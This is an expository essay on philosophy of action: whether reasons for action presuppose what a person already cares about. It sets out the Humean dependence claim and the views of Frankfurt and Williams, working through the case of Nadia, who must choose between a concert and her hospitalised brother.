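# Reasons and Caring: Whether Reasons for Action Presuppose What We Already Value

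## Reasons, caring and preference: the terms and the claim

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that it is raining, for example, is a reason to take an umbrella. Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason. Those in the tradition of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, hold that a fact is a reason for a person only if it connects with something she already wants, cares about or values. Others think that some reasons hold for everyone, either because certain things simply matter or, as followers of Immanuel Kant argue, because anyone who acts on reasons thereby takes on certain commitments. Much of the modern debate goes back to work in the 1970s by Thomas Nagel, Philippa Foot, Gilbert Harman, J. L. Mackie and Bernard Williams.

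Nadia has a ticket for a concert tonight, but her brother is alone in hospital. The fact that he is alone seems to be a reason for her to visit him. Would it still be a reason if she did not care about him at all?

Even an indifferent Nadia might want to keep the peace with her mother or to think well of herself, and a visit would help with either. So suppose that she has neither wish, that going to the hospital would serve nothing else she cares about, and that she knows all the facts. Some people feel sure that his being alone still counts in favour of going. Others no longer know what it would mean to call this a reason *for her* when going would serve none of her concerns.

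The concert is less puzzling. If Nadia loves the band, the fact that they are playing tonight is a reason for her to go, and if she can't bear them it isn't. Nearly everyone accepts that some reasons vary with taste in this way. The dispute is about whether all reasons work like this one. Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, uses a similar example, a party with dancing, to define the "Humean theory of reasons". The theory is that whatever explains why the dancing is a reason to go for someone who likes to dance, but not for someone who hates it, explains every other reason in the same way.

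### What a reason is

The word "reason" has two uses that are easily confused. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But if she acts because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will benefit, that benefit is her motivating reason, though it is not a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

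Sometimes a person acts for a motivating reason when there is no normative reason to act. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, and infidelity would hardly have favoured killing her anyway, so he had no normative reason to do it. The fact that he believed Iago's story explains the killing, but his motivating reason was her supposed infidelity. Many philosophers therefore distinguish explanatory reasons from motivating ones.

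The dispute about Nadia concerns normative reasons, and "reason" on its own here means a normative reason. Philosophers disagree about whether anything counts in favour of her going to the hospital if she is indifferent. Whether she will actually go is a psychological question, and presumably she won't.

Having a reason to go is also a smaller matter than whether she ought to go. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on how such reasons weigh against each other. So a philosopher can grant that indifferent Nadia has a reason to visit without saying that she should give up the concert. Someone who denies that she has this reason makes the strong claim that her brother's loneliness gives her no reason at all to visit, not even a slight one that the music outweighs.

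### Wanting, caring, valuing and preferring

The central thought of the Humean tradition, here called the *dependence claim*, is that a person's reasons presuppose something she already cares about or values. Its plausibility depends a good deal on which attitudes its defenders have in mind, and the ordinary English words for these attitudes are imprecise.

A *final end* is something a person wants for its own sake. Nadia wants a seat near the stage as a means to hearing the music properly, and she wants the music for itself. Defenders of the dependence claim accept that she can have reason to do things she does not care about directly. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, points out that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health and health requires vitamins. The dependence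 claim therefore allows for reasons a person has not noticed and reasons to do dull or painful things, and excludes only reasons unconnected to any of her final ends.

*Desiring* includes even slight and passing inclinations. *Caring* about something, in Frankfurt's sense, is wanting it and being committed to go on wanting it. Nadia may want another coffee and not mind if the desire goes away. But she cares about music, so she would mind if she noticed her love of it fading, and she might do something about it.

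Caring for a person involves more than this. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, observes that someone could come to want another person's good for itself, through a whim or an accidental association, and still have no concern for the person. She would be frustrated or disappointed if her wish failed, whereas someone who cared for him would be sad on his behalf. If Nadia wished for her brother's recovery without this concern for him, she would not be caring for him, though her wish might still give her a reason to act according to a philosopher who thinks any desire can supply one.

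To *value* something, Darwall writes, is "to see it as giving one reasons". Valuing is a broader attitude than a passing desire. A person's values can be mistaken, in which case they give her reasons only in her own view. Zhang's *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur* surveys other accounts, on which valuing is wanting to want something, judging it good, or some combination of judgement, motivation and feeling. Judging a thing good is probably not enough for valuing it. Zhang imagines a music lover who has learned to recognise the merits of death metal and has been to several concerts. She still thinks it good, but has decided never to go again because the headaches are not worth it.

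The difference between valuing something and judging it good matters in the hospital case. Nadia may sincerely agree that keeping a sick man company is a good thing to do, but regard it as no concern of hers. If her agreement counted as valuing, very few people would be as indifferent as the case requires, and the dependence claim would rule out very little.

A *preference* involves less than any of these attitudes. It is only a ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. Nadia might prefer the hospital to the concert because she loves her brother, fears her mother or no longer likes the band. Some theorists infer people's preferences from their behaviour alone. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, note that on this notion of "revealed preference" one could interpret virtually anything a person chose to do as an attempt to get what she most prefers. It would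 then be hard to see how anyone could use the theory to criticise people's choices.

### Three strengths of the dependence claim

Someone who says that reasons depend on what we care about may mean any of the following.

1. The condition claim: a person has a reason only if she has some fitting attitude.
2. The source claim: she has the reason because of that attitude.
3. The starting-point claim: she cannot work out what to care about except from what she already cares about.

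The condition claim is only that reasons and attitudes go together. It leaves open which explains the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) makes clear. Nadia may have a reason to visit because she would, on reflection, feel moved to go, or she may be such that she would feel moved because there is a reason and she responds to reasons. A philosopher who thinks the brother's loneliness matters in itself can give the second explanation, and so accept a version of the condition claim while rejecting the source claim.

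How much the condition claim demands depends on what "fitting attitude" means. On strict versions, Nadia must actually have the relevant desire now. On looser versions, it is enough that she would have it, or would feel some motivation, in better circumstances. Philosophers have proposed many such circumstances, including having full information, having gone through "cognitive psychotherapy", having the relevant facts vividly in mind, deliberating faultlessly from her existing motives, being rational, and being ideally virtuous. The conditions near the end of this list risk making the claim empty. If being virtuous just means responding to every reason there is, then a virtuous Nadia would by definition respond to this one, and we learn nothing from the claim about which reasons there are.

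Philosophers who discuss the Humean theory usually mean the source claim. If Nadia loves her brother, her reason to visit him is that he is alone. The source claim is easily misread as replacing this reason with the more self-absorbed thought that visiting would satisfy a desire of hers. Schroeder treats the desire as a background condition that explains why his being alone is a reason for her, but is not itself the reason or part of it.

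Darwall thinks that reasons of concern do not depend on concern in this way. If they did, Nadia's reasons would lapse as soon as she stopped caring. But in caring for her brother she takes him to be *worth* caring for, and on Darwall's account his worth makes facts about his good into reasons. This seems right as a description of how things look to someone who cares. A defender of the source claim can accept the description, since a background condition need not be anything Nadia thinks about. But the defender must then say that the appearance is misleading and that Nadia's reason would disappear if she stopped loving her brother, which some readers will find hard to accept.

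Frankfurt explicitly endorses the starting-point claim. He holds that someone who set aside all her convictions and tried to ask from a neutral position what it would be reasonable to care about could not even begin: "No one can pull himself up by his own bootstraps." The subject here shifts slightly, from reasons for *acting* to reasons for *caring*, and from what reasons there are to what a person can find out. Suppose Nadia, who is indifferent to her brother, wonders whether she should start to care about him. According to the starting-point claim, she can only consult her other concerns, such as her fondness for his children or her wish not to become a cold person. If none of them bears on the question, she has no basis for an answer.

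The starting-point claim doesn't quite follow from the source claim. Even if all Nadia's reasons came from her attitudes, a friend who knew her better than she knows herself might tell her what she has reason to care about, and she could believe it without working it out from her own concerns. Nor does the source claim follow from the starting-point claim, because there might be reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes but that people can discover only through things they already care about. An argument for one of the claims may therefore do little to support the others.

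### How the other views answer

On a *formal account*, rationality constrains only how preferences fit together, so if Nadia is indifferent and goes to the concert, she is not irrational as long as her preferences are consistent. On the *objective view*, her brother's being alone is a reason for her to visit, whatever she cares about, and if she is indifferent, she fails to respond to that reason. On the *Kantian view*, acting on any reason commits her to certain principles, and she has a reason to visit if those principles require her to give weight to someone in his position.

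### What hangs on the dispute

The debate is partly about a person's reasons to look after herself. Darwall describes someone in a depression who agrees that going out with friends would be better for him but asks why that should matter. Most people would say he is mistaken, and that his own good gives him reasons even while he cannot bring himself to care about it. A strict version of the dependence claim makes that hard to say, unless something else he cares about favours going out.

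The larger stake is morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three thoughts, each of which has many defenders:

- If there is a reason for someone to do something, then doing it would serve some desire of hers, and that desire is the source of the reason.
- If an act is wrong for someone, then there is a reason for her not to do it.
- Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever he or she wants.

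The three thoughts cannot all be true. Suppose that Hitler's order to carry out a genocide served some of his desires and frustrated none. If some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want, this one surely is. Since it was wrong, there was a reason for him not to do it. But if reasons come from desires, there was such a reason only if holding back would have served one of his desires, and we have supposed it would not. Together, then, the three thoughts imply that there both was and was not a reason for him to hold back.

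Philosophers have tried giving up each of these claims. Mackie concluded that nothing is morally wrong, because moral claims presuppose reasons that hold for everyone and no such reasons exist. Harman made wrongness relative, so that an act is wrong only for people who have reasons to avoid it. Foot denied that an act's wrongness gives everyone a reason to avoid it, which allows us to call the genocide wrong but not to say that Hitler had any reason against it. Schroeder remarks that any of these conclusions would be surprising, and many philosophers have instead given up the desire-based theory.

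Mackie's error theory appears to be unpopular among philosophers. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of 1,785 philosophers, 62 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts. On a more detailed question, which about a thousand answered, only 5 per cent favoured an error theory. These figures do not show that most philosophers reject desire-based reasons, since a philosopher can accept both such reasons and a form of realism, as Schroeder's book does.

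A theory can also tie reasons to motivation without the conflict, which arises only if a person's reasons depend on what she is *actually* like. Michael Smith holds that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all end up with the same desires, wherever they started. If so, everyone's reasons would agree, and moral reasons could hold for anyone. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's account of reasons but denies the convergence, because where people end up depends on where they begin. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, ties reasons to what would move a *rational* agent, which can also avoid the conflict. The condition claim therefore threatens morality only when the fitting attitude is one that a person might lack.

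Many philosophers hold that blaming someone implies that she had reason to act otherwise. If indifferent Nadia had no reason to visit, then her brother's resentment looks out of place, which seems wrong to many people. But we do not usually blame people for merely foolish choices, even when those choices go against their reasons. Blame must therefore require something more than acting against one's reasons, and that further thing might be enough for blame by itself. Perhaps her brother can resent her coldness as a fault of character without supposing that she overlooked a reason.

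The desire-based theory easily explains the concert case but has trouble with the hospital case. Schroeder argues that every view faces some version of this difficulty, because a complete account must cover both reasons that hold only for some people and reasons that hold for anyone. A philosopher who thinks the brother's loneliness is a reason for Nadia whatever she cares about must still explain why the band's playing tonight is a reason for her but not for the neighbour who can't stand them.

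## Frankfurt: caring and love as the source of reasons

Frankfurt thinks that a person's reasons come from what she cares about, and above all from what she loves. He rejects a version of the Humean view on which every desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He defends his view in his book *The Reasons of Love* and in two Tanner Lectures at Stanford University, all from 2004.

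### What caring adds to wanting

Frankfurt gives an example of wanting something without the commitment that caring adds. Someone at a table notices a crumb and feels like flicking it away. She doesn't mind having this desire, but she wouldn't care if it vanished before she moved her hand.

Wanting something for its own sake is not enough for caring about it either. In his review of *The Reasons of Love*, Quinn repeats the book's example of an ice cream cone, which Frankfurt wants simply for the pleasure of eating it. Frankfurt doesn't want the ice cream as a means to anything else, but he doesn't care about it.

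Frankfurt argues that some desires give no reason at all. He imagines that a desire to kill his son, whom he loves, comes over him out of nowhere, and that firing his pistol would satisfy it. If every desire gave some reason, he would have a slight reason to shoot, outweighed by much better reasons not to, and he finds that preposterous. In his view, a person who has a desire faces the problem of whether to accept it as her own or to disown and resist it. The object of the desire becomes one of her goals only if she accepts the desire, and facts give her reasons by bearing on her goals.

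It is not quite clear how much of this depends on love. Suikkanen, in *The Possibility of Love Independent Reasons*, reads Frankfurt as holding that all reasons come from love, and cites Christine Korsgaard and Niko Kolodny for similar readings. But the woman with the crumb accepts her desire to flick it away, and that seems to be enough to give her a reason to do so, though an utterly unimportant one. Perhaps the passages fit together best if any accepted desire can give a reason, while caring and love determine which reasons matter.

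### The regress of importance

A baseball batting title is important to a fan who cares who wins it, and probably to nobody else. Whatever affects the things people care about is also important to them, which is how vitamins could be important to Greeks who had never heard of them. Frankfurt allows in a footnote that we may also have to count what a person *would* care about if she were properly acquainted with it. But he says that someone who cared about nothing would have no reason to care about anything.

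The natural reply is that some things are important in themselves, whatever anyone feels about them. He argues against this as follows.

1. If everything would be exactly the same with a thing as without it, the thing is not important.
2. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if it makes an *important* difference.
3. To know whether a thing is important, one must therefore already know how to tell whether the difference it makes is important.
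4. The same is true of that difference, and so on without end.
5. So if judgements of importance have any ground, it must be something other than a further judgement of importance.
6. The ground is what the person in fact cares about.

Suppose Nadia wonders whether it is important to visit her brother. A visit would cheer him up, but is that important? It might help him recover, but is his recovery important? If she loves him, her questions can stop here, because she cares about his recovery for its own sake. If she is indifferent to him, they can stop only when she reaches something else she cares about.

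The last step does not follow from the others. They show at most that importance rests on something other than importance, and that could be value rather than caring. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, also begins from the point that many differences are trivial, but concludes that a thing is important to the extent that it makes a difference to intrinsic value, the value that things have in themselves. Importance and intrinsic value are distinct. A slip of the tongue may have far less intrinsic value or disvalue than a headache, and still be much more important because it wrecks someone's career. Importance, unlike intrinsic value, also depends on what else exists. Ben Jonson would have been a more important writer if Shakespeare had died very young. So if the brother's suffering is bad in itself, Nadia's questions can stop there whether or not she loves him.

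Frankfurt could answer that a fact about value does not explain why it should matter to Nadia. People reasonably take no interest in many things they recognise as valuable, because those things have no place in their lives. Kahane agrees that one can justifiably ignore events of immense importance in Moldovan history. But it is equally fair to ask why Nadia's caring about something should make it important, and people do sometimes ask this about their own concerns. Frankfurt answers that there is nothing further to appeal to, and a believer in intrinsic value can say the same about suffering.

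Caring therefore ends the regress no better than a basic evaluative fact does. It has other advantages, though, since nobody doubts that people care about things, and caring easily explains why the batting title is important to one person and not to another. But an appeal to value better explains how someone can care too much or too little. The philosophers Lovett and Riedener define a thing's importance as how much it is *fitting* to care about it, which reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. They judge the refugee crisis more important than Formula One, so a fan who cares more about the racing has his priorities wrong. For Frankfurt, the racing is more important to that fan, unless something else he cares about counts against it.

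### From what we can know to what there is

Suikkanen objects instead that the argument moves from a claim about how a person can tell what is important to a claim about what is important to her. Suikkanen's example is the Japanese soldiers who stayed on small Pacific islands after the Second World War, some until the early 1970s, believing that the war was still going on. When Americans tried to give them evidence that it had ended, their other beliefs led them to dismiss it as propaganda. The evidence was a reason to change their minds, even though they could not recognise it as one. Similarly, there might be reasons to love something even if a person's existing loves prevent her from seeing those reasons.

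Frankfurt could restate the regress without mentioning knowledge. If the importance of each thing consisted in the importance of some other thing, nothing would be important. But this version again shows only that importance must rest on something other than the importance of other things. To show that this is *the person's own* caring, he seems to need the further assumption that she could recognise what is important to her from her own perspective. Suikkanen is right that Frankfurt does not defend this assumption.

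The comparison with belief is limited, because the soldiers were wrong about a fact and Frankfurt thinks there is no corresponding fact for our loves to get wrong. Suikkanen does not try to prove that there is one, but is right that Frankfurt's argument fails to rule out reasons independent of love. Suikkanen adds that even without an external standard, we can ask what a person would love if her loves were better informed and more coherent. This point is less damaging, because Frankfurt already partly grants it in the footnote about proper acquaintance.

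In a related argument in the book, Frankfurt says that the question of what one has reason to care about is "systematically inchoate", because nobody can investigate it without criteria that already amount to an answer. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, replies that someone inquiring into ordinary facts also relies on beliefs and standards she already has. Relying on them would beg the question only if she could not revise them as she went along. Nadia has to begin from what she cares about now, but this alone doesn't determine what she will conclude.

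### Love as a source of reasons

Frankfurt treats love as a special kind of caring. The lover wants the good of what she loves for its own sake, takes its interests as her own and would accept no substitute for it. She cannot start or stop loving it just by deciding to. She may love a person, a country, a tradition or an ideal. Frankfurt thinks that, among relationships between people, the love of parents for small children comes closest to a pure example. He considers romantic love a poor model because so much else comes with it.

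In *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) says that his children are precious to him because he loves them, and that he loved them before he knew much about their characters. This reverses a common view, on which we love people because we see value in them. If his children turned out to be "ferociously wicked", he might come to regret his love, but he suspects it would continue.

Frankfurt explains how love gives reasons with an example from Bernard Williams. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. Williams thought that if the man reasons that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt thinks the right number of thoughts is zero. He adds that the reason comes from the man's love, not from the marriage, since husband and wife might detest each other. Part of loving someone is taking her needs as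 reasons to help, so a man who loves the drowning woman doesn't need to look for a reason.

According to Suikkanen, Michael Bratman objects that a step is missing here. Even if love involves *treating* someone's needs as reasons, it doesn't follow that they *are* reasons. Suikkanen also asks how love could generate reasons if we had no reason to love. Frankfurt would presumably reply that there is no independent fact about reasons for the lover to get right or wrong. The missing step would then be unnecessary, but whether there is such a fact is the point in dispute, and the regress argument did not show that there isn't one.

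**Does love respond to value?** Frankfurt accepts that seeing value in something can arouse love, but denies that love requires it. McKeever (2019), in *What Can We Learn about Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account of Love?*, offers some everyday evidence for this view. "I just do" is a reasonable answer to why you love someone, but a strange answer to why you admire or hate her. Friends may also argue us into admiring a person, but not into loving her, and they seldom argue us out of loving her.

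This shows that love is not very responsive to argument, but not that it has nothing to do with value. Moran points out that a person who gives reasons for caring about his work or his family may be trying to make his caring easier to understand rather than to prove anything. He may describe what satisfies him in it and how it connects with his other values. The fact that love is involuntary doesn't help Frankfurt's case much either, since we don't choose our beliefs, and they still respond to reasons. Frankfurt also says that love can turn out to be "misguided" because its object is not what we thought. If love never depended on what its object was like, he can only mean that the love now conflicts with other things we care about.

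Frankfurt grants that a person can love something they recognise as worthless, or even "utterly bad", and calls such a love a misfortune. In *Meaning in Life*, by contrast, Susan Wolf (2014) holds that meaning tends to come from loving something *worthy*, by which she means objectively valuable. Frankfurt can criticise a worthless love when it damages other things the person loves, as when devotion to a cruel friend is ruining a man's family, but he has no such criticism of someone whose loves are all bad and fit together well.

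Suikkanen illustrates the problem with a rapist who loves neither his victim nor any moral ideal. Frankfurt's view implies that this man has no reason not to rape her. Suikkanen is as certain that the man does have such a reason as he is of having hands, so he concludes that one of Frankfurt's premises must be false. Frankfurt could point to things nearly everyone loves, such as staying alive, being healthy and having some contact with other people, but a man can love all of these and care nothing for a stranger. Schroeder responds to such cases by looking among the wrongdoer's countless desires for one that the crime would frustrate. Frankfurt can't respond this way, because he denies that just any desire gives a reason.

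Frankfurt can still say that the act is wrong, and that we have reasons to prevent it and to be angry with the man who does it. He thinks moral anger is directed at someone who deliberately injures an ideal of human relationships that we love. This fits blame better, in his view, than a charge of irrationality does, since "Our response to sinners is not the same as our response to fools." That seems right about blame, but it doesn't give the rapist a reason to stop. Frankfurt adds that even someone who knew exactly what morality commands would have to decide how much to care about it. He has to accept that some wrongdoers have no reason to stop, and for readers as certain as Suikkanen this is a strong objection to the whole view.

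### Volitional necessity and objectivity

McKeever describes a serial killer's wife who finds her husband's actions unconscionable and believes she ought to stop loving him, but cannot bring herself to. The limit is on what she can will, not on what is logically or physically possible, and Frankfurt calls such a limit a *volitional necessity*. Love involves two of them, since the lover cannot help loving and therefore cannot help counting the good of what she loves as a reason.

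An addict can't help wanting a drug, either. But for Frankfurt, the addict gives in unwillingly, whereas someone who loves wholeheartedly does not want to be free of her love. She accepts its authority as legitimate, not just inescapable. The killer's wife doesn't fit either description, because she is at odds with herself. Frankfurt knows that people are often like this, but he stipulates "in order to keep my discussion here fairly simple" that lovers are never conflicted about what they love.

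This simplification matters because Frankfurt compares a divided will to a self-contradictory belief. Moran objects that two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, while two conflicting desires may both be for something worth having. The person might find a way to satisfy both if she doesn't give one up too soon. Quinn adds that Augustine's later creativity owed something to the spiritual crisis in which his will was divided. If they are right, a person can have good reasons on both sides of an inner conflict, and can take them seriously before her will is united.

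Volitional necessity also explains how Frankfurt can call norms objective while holding that they are "grounded only in ourselves". What a person loves is not up to her, and she can be mistaken about it. Nadia might believe she cares more about music than about her brother, then find when he falls ill that she can't bring herself to go to a concert. A fact about her own will made her belief false. Frankfurt thinks moral truths seem necessary for a similar reason. We are aware of having no choice, he thinks, and mistakenly locate the necessity in the world outside us.

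This modest kind of objectivity explains why a person can't change her reasons simply by wishing to. It doesn't guarantee that people whose wills differ have any reasons in common, and many who ask for objective moral truths want that guarantee.

### The man who preferred his finger

David Hume wrote that it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that someone with this preference may draw valid inferences as well as anyone, and so be *formally* rational. But we would call him crazy, and Frankfurt thinks we would mean it literally. The man is *volitionally* irrational, which is a defect in how he is disposed to choose rather than in how he thinks.

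Accepting the scratch would not make him rational if he first had to weigh it against the end of the world. Having to think about it would show that something was wrong with him. Destroying the world to save one's finger is conceivable, since it involves no logical contradiction, but Frankfurt calls it "unthinkable", meaning that a rational person could not bring himself to do it. The same goes for loving death, crippling injury, isolation or boredom. We can understand someone who accepts one of these to escape something worse, but not someone who is drawn to it for its own sake.

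This is why Frankfurt does not hold a purely formal account. On a formal account, Hume's man is not irrational as long as his preferences are consistent, whereas Frankfurt thinks the man's preference itself is irrational. But Frankfurt doesn't hold the objective view either. An objectivist would say that the man fails to see how much the world matters. Frankfurt says that people who love death or suffering have not overlooked or miscalculated anything, and that their will is "deformed" only "from our point of view". The standard they violate comes from human nature, which could have been different.

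A defender of the formal account may suspect that "irrational" here just means "very unlike us". For Frankfurt, Hume's man is irrational because he is ready to do something that we could not bring ourselves to do under any circumstances, not merely because he differs from us. Yet an inability to choose something is not always a sign of reason. Someone who grew up with a strong prejudice might find it unthinkable to eat with members of another group. Frankfurt could reply that only the necessities all human beings share belong to volitional rationality in the full sense. That excludes the prejudice, but it remains unclear why being shared should make an inability rational.

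If human nature changed until everyone felt as Hume's man does, Frankfurt's account seems to imply that his preference would no longer be irrational, since nothing outside the human will could make it so. An objectivist would say that everyone had gone mad. Most people would probably side with the objectivist at first, but Frankfurt can explain this reaction too, since we are judging with the wills we have now.

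### Whether we need a reason to go on living

Williams held that a person's projects, his ambitions and plans, propel him into the future and give him a reason for living. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of people who are seriously depressed. The rest of us intend to go on living anyway, and want worthwhile projects to avoid being bored. We agree that a man had a reason to save his own life without first asking about his projects. The reason comes from his love of living, which Frankfurt presumes is a result of natural selection. A person can love living without enjoying it. Many people put up with great suffering to stay alive, and those who are so miserable that they want to die would, he thinks, prefer to be rid of the misery and stay alive.

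The example of self-defence supports Frankfurt, at least about what ordinarily moves people. But both philosophers trace the reason to live to something in the person's own attitudes, so they share a difficulty. Darwall's depressed man agrees that going out would be good for him but can't see why that should matter. If his love of life and his interest in any project have both faded, Frankfurt might say that the love is still there underneath, or that the man loves other people who need him. Either may well be true of most people in this condition. If neither were true of him, Frankfurt would have no reason to offer, while most people would still think that the man's own good gave him one.

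### What we can correct, and what we cannot

The philosopher Robert Adams argues that taking values seriously includes watching for mistakes in our views of them, and that this supports the view that some reasons are independent of us. Frankfurt replies that his own account allows for many mistakes. A person who wants both worldly success and peace of mind may discover that pursuing one interferes with the other, and learn which she loves more by finding out what each involves. She may have misunderstood the people or ideals she loves, or what loving them requires of her. She may also have misunderstood herself, since people are often wrong about what they care about and what they could bring themselves to do.

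Once a person has learned as much as possible about herself and what she cares about, Frankfurt says, "There is nothing else to get right." Nadia is indifferent, knows all the facts, and has no other concern that a visit would serve, so she has made no mistake.

Two people might both correct their views in all these ways and remain enemies, because what one cares about requires her to destroy what the other loves. There may then be no basis for calling either irrational, and Frankfurt concludes that they can only separate or "slug it out". He finds this discouraging, but regards it as a fact of life and not a fault in his theory. No theory of reasons can stop people from fighting, but an objectivist, unlike Frankfurt, can at least say that one side may be wrong about what is worth loving.

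## Williams: reasons reached from existing motives

The English philosopher Bernard Williams sets a weaker condition on a person's attitudes than Frankfurt does. On his view, Nadia can have a reason to visit her brother without loving him, or even caring about him in Frankfurt's sense. She needs only a motive, of almost any kind, from which she could reason her way to going. His main statement of this view is *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), a short paper that philosophers have argued about ever since. In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), he wrote that something in his view, or in how he had put it, "easily leads to misunderstanding".

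Williams begins with two interpretations of the sentence "Nadia has a reason to visit". On the *internal* interpretation, the sentence is false unless she has some motive that a visit would serve. On the *external* interpretation, it can be true even if she has no such motive. He argues that statements about reasons are never true when interpreted externally. His view is a version of the condition claim, and it does not imply that every motive supplies a reason.

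### Amending the simple model

The simplest internal model is that a person has a reason to do something if, and only if, doing it would serve one of her desires. Williams calls this model "sub-Humean", because Hume's own view was more complicated, and amends it with four propositions:

1. A statement that someone has an internal reason is false if she has no suitable motive.
2. A motive gives her no reason to do something if the motive rests on a false belief, or if she is wrong to think that the act would serve it.
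3. She can be mistaken about her reasons, believing in some that she lacks and missing others that she has.
4. She can discover her reasons by deliberating.

The condition about false belief comes from the case of a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. It sounds very odd to say that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Yet if he does drink it, we will explain his action as we explain any action done for a reason, by citing what he wanted and what he believed. Williams concludes that the man only thinks he has a reason, because his desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking petrol would not satisfy his desire for gin. The man still acts rationally, given what he believes.

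People can also have reasons they don't know about. If Nadia loves her brother but doesn't know he is in hospital, she has a reason to go there. Williams adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely on what she is doing. Otherwise we should say only that she *would* have a reason if she knew. She may also be unaware of one of her own motives, but an unconscious motive gives her a reason only if the action could answer a question about what to do that arises partly from that motive. If someone keeps washing his hands out of unconscious guilt, the guilt explains the washing but gives him no reason to wash, because washing relieves the guilt only symbolically.

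### The motivational set and sound deliberation

Williams calls the stock of motives from which a person deliberates her *subjective motivational set*. It includes her desires as well as her dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects. None of these has to be selfish. Even if Nadia has no wish to see her brother, her set might contain loyalty to her family or a tendency to feel sorry for lonely people, and either could lead her to visit him in the hospital.

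Deliberation, too, is more than finding means to ends. Williams does not even count the bare discovery that an act would bring about something one wants as practical reasoning. He does count working out the most convenient or pleasant way of getting it, and he mentions several other kinds of deliberation:

- Combining aims. Nadia might manage both the hospital and the concert by going to the ward in the afternoon.
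- Weighing aims that conflict. She can decide which matters more to her without measuring both in some common currency, such as pleasure.
- Specifying a vague aim. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would make it entertaining.
- Imagining outcomes. A person who pictures what something would be like may lose her desire for it, or acquire a new one.

Williams's view allows for many more reasons than it first seems to, because deliberation includes imagination. Suppose Nadia has never pictured her brother lying awake on the ward with nobody to talk to, and that she would want to visit him if she did. Then she already has a reason to visit. She knew all the facts in the original case, but a person can know a fact without having it vividly in mind. On Williams's view, she has no reason to visit only if no amount of sound deliberation, including imagination, would make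 her want to.

Williams allows imagination a part in deliberation. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thinks a theory ought to preserve this vagueness. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Finlay (2009) reports Rachel Cohon's objection that we must know what counts as rational deliberation before we can judge whether existing motives limit its results. If a sudden change of heart can count as the result of deliberation, almost anyone might have almost any reason. Williams can reply that our judgements about people's reasons are vague in just these cases. Our judgement about Nadia does seem vague, but this vagueness makes his view harder to test against examples.

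Williams accepts some hard consequences. A man may need medicine but have no interest in his health. If his indifference does not rest on a false belief, and he could not overcome it by deliberating, he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams points out that we seldom know all this about anyone. When we insist that the man has a reason, we usually suspect that "at some level he must want to be well". The same may often be true of people like Darwall's depressed man.

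Williams likewise thinks a person has reason to give the distant future as much weight as the near future only if she happens to have a prudent psychology (Harrison and Craig 1998, *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who will travel to Israel in six months and regret knowing no Hebrew. She seems to have a reason to start studying now, even if she does not yet care about that regret. Many philosophers think such intuitions are harder to give up than intuitions about moral reasons.

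Williams does not require people to think about their own motives whenever they deliberate. He wrote in 2001 that an agent need not have the thought that something is a reason *in virtue of* his motivational set. Such a requirement would be unattractive, because someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not think that this depends on what she happens to want. Queloz (2024) argues in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that Williams can agree with her. Her motives may be what allows a fact to make sense to her as a reason, even if she does not think about them, much as she needs eyes to see but does not see her own eyes. This view of motives is close to Schroeder's treatment of desires as background conditions.

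### Owen Wingrave

Williams takes his main example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivational set would lead him to enlist by deliberation. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to do so, and they would not take it back on learning what Owen is like. They would mean it externally. Williams argues that what they say cannot be true:

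1. If the family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he intentionally does.
3. The bare truth that there is an external reason cannot explain his enlisting, because it was supposedly true all along, while he had no motive to enlist.
4. His *believing* that there is such a reason might explain it. But then, in coming to believe it, he must acquire a new motive.
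5. He must acquire the motive in the right way. If his family's rhetoric merely swept him along, that would not show that they were right. He has to come to believe in the reason by thinking about the matter correctly, and acquire the motive because he believes in it.
6. So the family's statement must imply that Owen would come to want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever motives he began with.
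7. But deliberation has to start from existing motives, and none of Owen's leads to enlisting. If one did, the reason would be internal.

Williams concludes that external statements are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, for example that things would be better if Owen joined up. He accepts that we can call a man cruel, selfish or imprudent whatever his motives are. But he calls the further suggestion that the man is being irrational "bluff".

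An opponent may reply that rational people are disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, so Owen would become motivated as soon as he accepted his family's claim. Williams answers that this doesn't explain what Owen would be believing, or what would make it true.

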